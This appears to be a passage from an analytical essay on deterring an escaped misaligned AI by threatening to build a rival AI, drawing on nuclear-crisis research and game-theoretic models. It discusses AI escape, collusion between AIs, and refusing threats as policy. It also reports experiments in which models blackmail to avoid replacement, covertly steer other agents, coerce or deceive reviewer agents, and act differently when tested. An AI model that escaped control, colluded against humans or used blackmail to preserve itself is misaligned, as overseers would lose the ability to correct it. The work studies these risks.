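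Sechser and Fuhrmann say that nuclear weapons are a poor way to seize territory or free hostages, and that using them would hurt the challenger more than winning most disputes would help it. In theory, a government could get around this by making threats that leave something to chance. They find that governments rarely do, because leaders prefer to stay in control. Of the 41 failed threats by nuclear-armed challengers, they count only two that involved significant nuclear brinkmanship. This is a reason to doubt that officials would start an AI race that might kill them.

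Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a more favorable conclusion about nuclear weapons from a different set of cases, crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a greater risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which analyzes a similar data set of 52 observations, reports that the side with the larger arsenal was over ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

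But those 52 observations were 26 pairs of countries, each counted once from either side. If one country wins, the other doesn't, so the second observation adds little information. Kroenig tried to allow for this, but Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found an error in how his data grouped the pairs. When they corrected it and used a method better suited to small samples, the p-value (the chance of seeing so strong a pattern if superiority made no difference) rose from 0.003 to 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

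They also questioned several of the cases. France, for example, had no usable nuclear weapons during the 1961 Berlin crisis. In all but two of the pairs, the country with the larger arsenal also had stronger conventional forces, so it is hard to tell which advantage mattered. Kroenig defended the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, saying that it held up in a wide variety of tests and that other scholars had long accepted the underlying data.

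Most of the crises in both studies didn't involve a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser looked for demands that a government had backed with an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and found only ten since 1945. They judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. If they were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

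The absence of a nuclear war is not very reassuring. Kroenig's data cover 20 crises. If each had carried a 14% risk of nuclear war, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without one.

### Which threats get into the data

Success rates can also mislead because governments choose when to make threats and how much to demand. A post on Duck of Minerva gives the hypothetical example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If both succeed half the time, the strong states still gain three times as much on average. Nuclear weapons could similarly help states gain more without raising the share of their threats that succeed.

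Sechser and Fuhrmann also checked whether nuclear-armed countries pick harder fights, and found the reverse. About 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% for other challengers. But Kyle Beardsley, reviewing their work in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, argued that some results may depend on arbitrary choices, such as which country to label the challenger in the Cuban crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann count that crisis as an American success without accounting for the missiles in Turkey.

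Downes and Glaser think the greater problem is that opponents who expect to lose drop out early. Those who remain have already considered the other side's weapons and decided to stand firm. The size of each side's arsenal is then a poor predictor of who will win, and the outcome depends on what the two sides learn about each other during the crisis. Arsenals matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945.

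An AI capable of escaping would probably have realized beforehand that humans could build a rival. If it escaped anyway, it may not fear a rival much, or may doubt that humans would dare to build one. Telling it that a rival is possible would then change nothing, and humans would have to show that they were more determined to build one, or closer to finishing it, than the AI had assumed. Announcing the threat before any AI had escaped might work better, but the AIs it failed to deter would be the ones least likely to give way later.

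Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains the conflicting results more generally by arguing that different nuclear crises follow different logics. This makes it risky to apply an average from them to an AI. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Powell cites, notes that confidence in nuclear deterrence comes largely from the calmer decades after 1962, when both superpowers had learned where the limits were. A first confrontation with an escaped AI would be more like the years before the Cuban missile crisis, since neither side would know how far it could push the other.

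### Weapons that survive an attack

The largest difference from nuclear crises may be that an opponent can destroy a rival AI before it is finished. Pauly and McDermott limit their argument to cases where neither side can wipe out the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, and Powell's model also starts from that situation. A side that could do so could attack without being destroyed in return. A country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate after an attack, but if humans had only one training run and its data centre was destroyed, they would have nothing to retaliate with.

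Higgins and colleagues found that winning a crisis was more consistently linked to having nuclear forces that could survive an attack than to having a larger arsenal, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. If something similar held for AI, humans would gain more from protecting a rival project than from making the rival more powerful.

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection could matter. Suppose an incumbent with X = 9 would attack the project as soon as it refused to comply, with a 70% chance of success and no loss to itself. The project would survive only 30% of the time, so a surviving project would need a 33% chance of producing a loose rival to leave the incumbent facing a 10% risk. If humans kept copies of the unfinished model at three sites, any of which could complete it, and each site had an independent 30% chance of surviving,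 at least one would survive about 66% of the time. The necessary chance would then fall to about 15%.

But every extra site adds a place where the model could escape or someone could steal it. If each site carried a 2% risk of this even after the incumbent had complied, three sites would carry a combined risk of about 6%, while humans with Y = 100 couldn't accept even 1%.

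## Would a misaligned AI fear a rival and give way?

Protecting a rival AI from attack achieves nothing if the incumbent AI doesn't mind the rival escaping. The threat works only if the incumbent would lose heavily to the rival and would change its behavior to avoid that loss. But the incumbent might see the rival as a likely ally, or it might fear the rival and still refuse to give in to threats.

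### Would the two AIs fight or share?

The bargaining model gives one reason to expect an alliance. Two AIs of similar power would both lose by fighting, so some division of the future should exist that both prefer to war. They might also find it easier to agree with each other than with humans. They could consider thousands of proposals in the time a human committee took to read one, and each might be able to inspect the other's code. If they knew how to give an AI chosen goals, they could build a joint successor that pursued a mix of their goals and give it their resources. Humans could not easily join such a deal because they would have no reliable way to check the successor's goals.

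However, two AIs that are misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too. They would want the same energy and computing power for different purposes, and each would know that the other was willing to lie and steal. Neither could sue the other for breaking a deal, whereas humans can at least offer a contract that their courts will enforce. Humans could also offer the rival a safe future in return for revealing the incumbent's hiding places, and a single betrayal could be enough to end an alliance between the AIs. Inspecting each other's code may not help much either, since a neural network's goals aren't written in its code, and the AIs would need a way to read them that their developers hadn't found.

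Both sides of this argument can appeal to the history of colonization. Colonial powers fought one another for territory, and some native peoples did better than others by choosing the right side. But few ended up better off than if no colonizers had come. A war between two AIs could likewise hurt the incumbent without saving humans.

The incumbent might also try to turn the rival into an ally while humans were still building it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could steer one another. In one experiment, two agents did research together, and one had secret instructions to divert the other into unproductive work. These instructions made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction, and over 62 points more likely when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. If developers used AI agents to help train the rival, an incumbent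 with similar skills could try to influence what the rival wanted.

### What X depends on

An incumbent with X = 9 should comply once the risk of a loose rival passes 10%, because the smallest risk that works is 1/(1 + X). X depends on three values:

X = (value of complying − value if the rival gets loose) / (value of defying with no rival − value of complying)

The following table uses invented numbers. Defying the humans is worth 100 to the incumbent if no rival appears, and complying is worth 90.

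| What the incumbent expects if the rival gets loose | Value | X | Smallest risk that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain defeat | 0 | 9 | 10% |
| An even split of the future | 50 | 4 | 20% |
| A split in its favor | 80 | 1 | 50% |
| A 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 5% of everything | 85.5 | 0.45 | 69% |
| A very good alliance | 95 | −0.5 | None |

When X is below zero, the incumbent would rather see the rival released than comply, so even the certainty of release would not make it comply. If an alliance with the rival were worth more than 100 to the incumbent, it would want humans to build the rival.

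An incumbent AI that has been growing for months may expect to defeat a new rival easily, which would weaken the threat as much as friendship between the two would. Humans would then have to build a rival strong enough to frighten the incumbent, and that rival would also be more dangerous to humans.

The incumbent probably wouldn't know in advance whether it could come to terms with the rival. Suppose it assigns probability a to a split worth 80 and otherwise expects defeat, worth 0. Then X = 9 − 8a. If a is 50%, X is 5 and the smallest risk that would make the incumbent give way is about 17%. If a is 90%, that risk rises to about 36%. With Y = 100 and a 5% chance that the threat fails, humans could accept a risk of at most 19%, so the threat wouldn't be worth making if a were above about 59%. Humans with a lower Y could accept more risk, so they could still threaten an incumbent that thought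 an alliance was likely.

An alliance is most attractive to an incumbent that is losing. Suppose the incumbent values resources in proportion to how much it gets, and would split everything evenly with its ally. An incumbent with a 70% chance of beating humans alone would not want to share, since even certain victory with an ally would give it only 50% of the resources. But an incumbent with a 30% chance would gain from an ally that raised their joint chance to 90%, because its expected share would rise to 45%. Humans who had nearly beaten the incumbent should therefore be especially careful about offering it a possible partner.

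The threat is also less believable if the two AIs might form an alliance. Humans with nothing left to lose were willing to build the rival because the two AIs might hold each other in check. If the humans expected the AIs to cooperate, they would no longer have that reason to build the rival rather than give in.

### A policy of never giving in

An incumbent AI that feared the rival might still refuse to give in, in order to deter threats. If humans were sure it would never give in, they would have no reason to threaten it, since they would risk letting a rival loose and gain nothing. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms hope to deter kidnappers in the same way.

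Refusing is harder to justify if somebody makes the threat anyway. If the race has started and the risk is 20%, an incumbent with X = 9 does better by complying. The puzzle about nuclear retaliation is similar. Gauthier's exception for policies would allow an agent to keep refusing if it expected the policy to leave it better off overall.

Soares and Yudkowsky have defended a decision theory that goes further in this direction. Under this theory, an agent should choose the policy that works best given that others can predict what it will do. In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim unless the victim pays. She can predict who will pay and runs the program only against them, so anyone who would refuse is safe from her.

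A calculation, which comes from neither Gauthier nor Soares and Yudkowsky, shows when refusing is worthwhile. Suppose humans threaten an incumbent that they know will comply with probability t, and one that they know will refuse with a lower probability u. The incumbent scores 1 if it gets its way and 0 if it complies. A policy of complying is then worth 1 − t on average. If π is the chance that defiance leads to a loose rival, a policy of refusing is worth

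1 − uπ(1 + X).

Refusing is the better policy if

u/t < 1/(π(1 + X)).

With X = 9 and π = 0.11, refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than one threat in 11. At π = 0.20 it has to prevent more than half of them, and at π = 1 more than nine in ten. This is a problem for the advice to threaten the smallest risk that will work. When the risk is barely above the minimum, the incumbent loses very little by refusing, so even a slight chance of discouraging threats can make refusal worthwhile.

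The policy can't discourage anyone who doesn't know about it. The incumbent could announce that it never gives in, but an AI that planned to give in would have reason to announce the same thing. If humans couldn't tell the difference, u would be about equal to t, and the incumbent would gain nothing by refusing.

Refusing would also be pointless against a warning, because humans who would really rather build a rival than surrender would do so after any refusal, whatever the incumbent's policy. A sensible policy would therefore be to refuse threats and heed warnings. But humans would then have a reason to present every threat as a warning, so the incumbent would have a reason to doubt them.

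A gentler approach is to change what the threatener can usefully threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way, but carrying out the threat would not harm Bob's business. Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off.

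They tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Simply telling the model about the goal worked much less well than training it to respond correctly. A three-step method did about as well as training. The model first identifies a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then answers the ordinary threat.

Surrogate goals probably wouldn't help humans facing an escaped AI. They protect the target of a threat by diverting the threatener to a substitute threat, which must harm the threatener as much to carry out as the original. Here humans are making the threat, and anything that harmed them as much as releasing a rival AI would ruin them too.

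### When both sides commit first

If humans can commit to the threat before the incumbent AI commits to refusing, the incumbent should comply. If the incumbent commits first and humans know it, they should not make the threat. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, a problem that researchers on AI conflict call a commitment race.

The table uses an 11% risk that a rival gets loose, with X = 9 and Y = 10. Each side's score is on its own scale.

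| | Incumbent free to comply | Incumbent committed to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans not committed | Humans 0, incumbent 1 | Humans 0, incumbent 1 |
| Humans committed to the threat | Humans 1, incumbent 0 | Humans −1.1, incumbent −0.1 |

If humans and the incumbent AI both commit without seeing what the other has done, each ends up worse off than if it had given way. With a device certain to release the rival, humans would score −10 and the incumbent −9.

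Hurrying also means committing with less information. A government that binds itself before any AI escapes can't know what the AI will want or whether the AI will be able to comply, and an AI that resolves early never to give in can't know whether the humans it will face are bluffing or desperate.

The two sides would also commit in different ways. Humans might need months to pass a law or build a device, and everyone would see them doing it. The incumbent AI could settle on a policy almost instantly and without telling anyone. It might even decide to act as though it had always held the policy, so that no human commitment could count as earlier. But a secret policy can't stop humans from making the threat. They could commit in public, believing that the incumbent was free to comply, and discover its policy only when it refused.

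### Experiments with current models

Several researchers have tested how AI models behave in simulated confrontations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides declared their intentions and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions didn't have to match their declarations.

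The models rarely backed down. They made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent took a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

The game's rules partly explain this. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so conceding made a player more likely to lose. The 27% figure also reflects GPT-5.2's behavior more than the effect of threats in general, because that model made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through. Claude, which followed through more often, did only slightly better, at 29%.

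Payne's games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more aggressive than the model had chosen, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. Only the model that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended, and no model told its opponent. Opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. If an incumbent likewise mistook a lapse in a rival project for a deliberate step, it might prepare to attack instead of giving way.

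GPT-5.2 was much more dangerous in games with a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Its stated reason in one case was that the alternative was certain defeat. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. The result is still worrying for compellent threats, which need deadlines.

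Smith and colleagues tested coercion in more ordinary work. One agent was trying to get approval for a proposal that a second agent, the reviewer, had good reason to reject. The first agent had tools for disrupting the reviewer's work or exposing a named person to harm. Instructing it to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for instructing it to deceive. In 77% of rejections that followed a threat, the reviewer stated that the threat had no bearing on its decision. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

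The reviewers had instructions to judge proposals by a written policy, and the threats gave them little to fear for themselves. This explains their resistance more simply than a policy of never giving in. When Smith and colleagues had agents negotiate over meeting times instead, coercion was more effective and more destructive. The coercive agent got its preferred time in 54% of runs, up from 3% without pressure, but another 45% ended with no meeting.

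Other tests come closer to the fear of a rival, because the model learns that its developers or employers plan to replace it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in fictional workplaces, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) puts the blackmail rates at 79% to 96%. Those figures may describe the models that blackmailed most often, since the same paper cites a study by Gomez that found an average of 39% across ten models in the blackmail scenario. Gomez also found that the rate fell to about 1% when the models could instead take their concerns to an independent channel.

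Newer models may have learned to pass this test. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, the models refused or ran out of space while explaining why they would refuse. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. In a follow-up to its own work, Anthropic advises caution in interpreting how often such failures appear, because its researchers deliberately look for striking cases. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

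A model's decisions can vary with the language of the prompt, or even when the same question is repeated. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the attack wasn't needed for victory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models by asking every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

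These results are not a reliable guide to a future incumbent's character, and they give no reliable estimate of X or of the chance that such an AI would refuse. The models were playing parts that researchers had written, and a prompt or scoring rule determined what they stood to lose. An escaped AI would have its own goals and real losses to fear. It might also be far better at judging whether humans meant what they said, and it could have read the experiments.

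These experiments are evidence against assuming that an AI will give way whenever that is its best choice in a simple model. This matters most to humans with Y = 100, because a failure rate of one in eleven is enough to rule out the threat for them. The experiments don't justify confidence that the true rate is lower than that.
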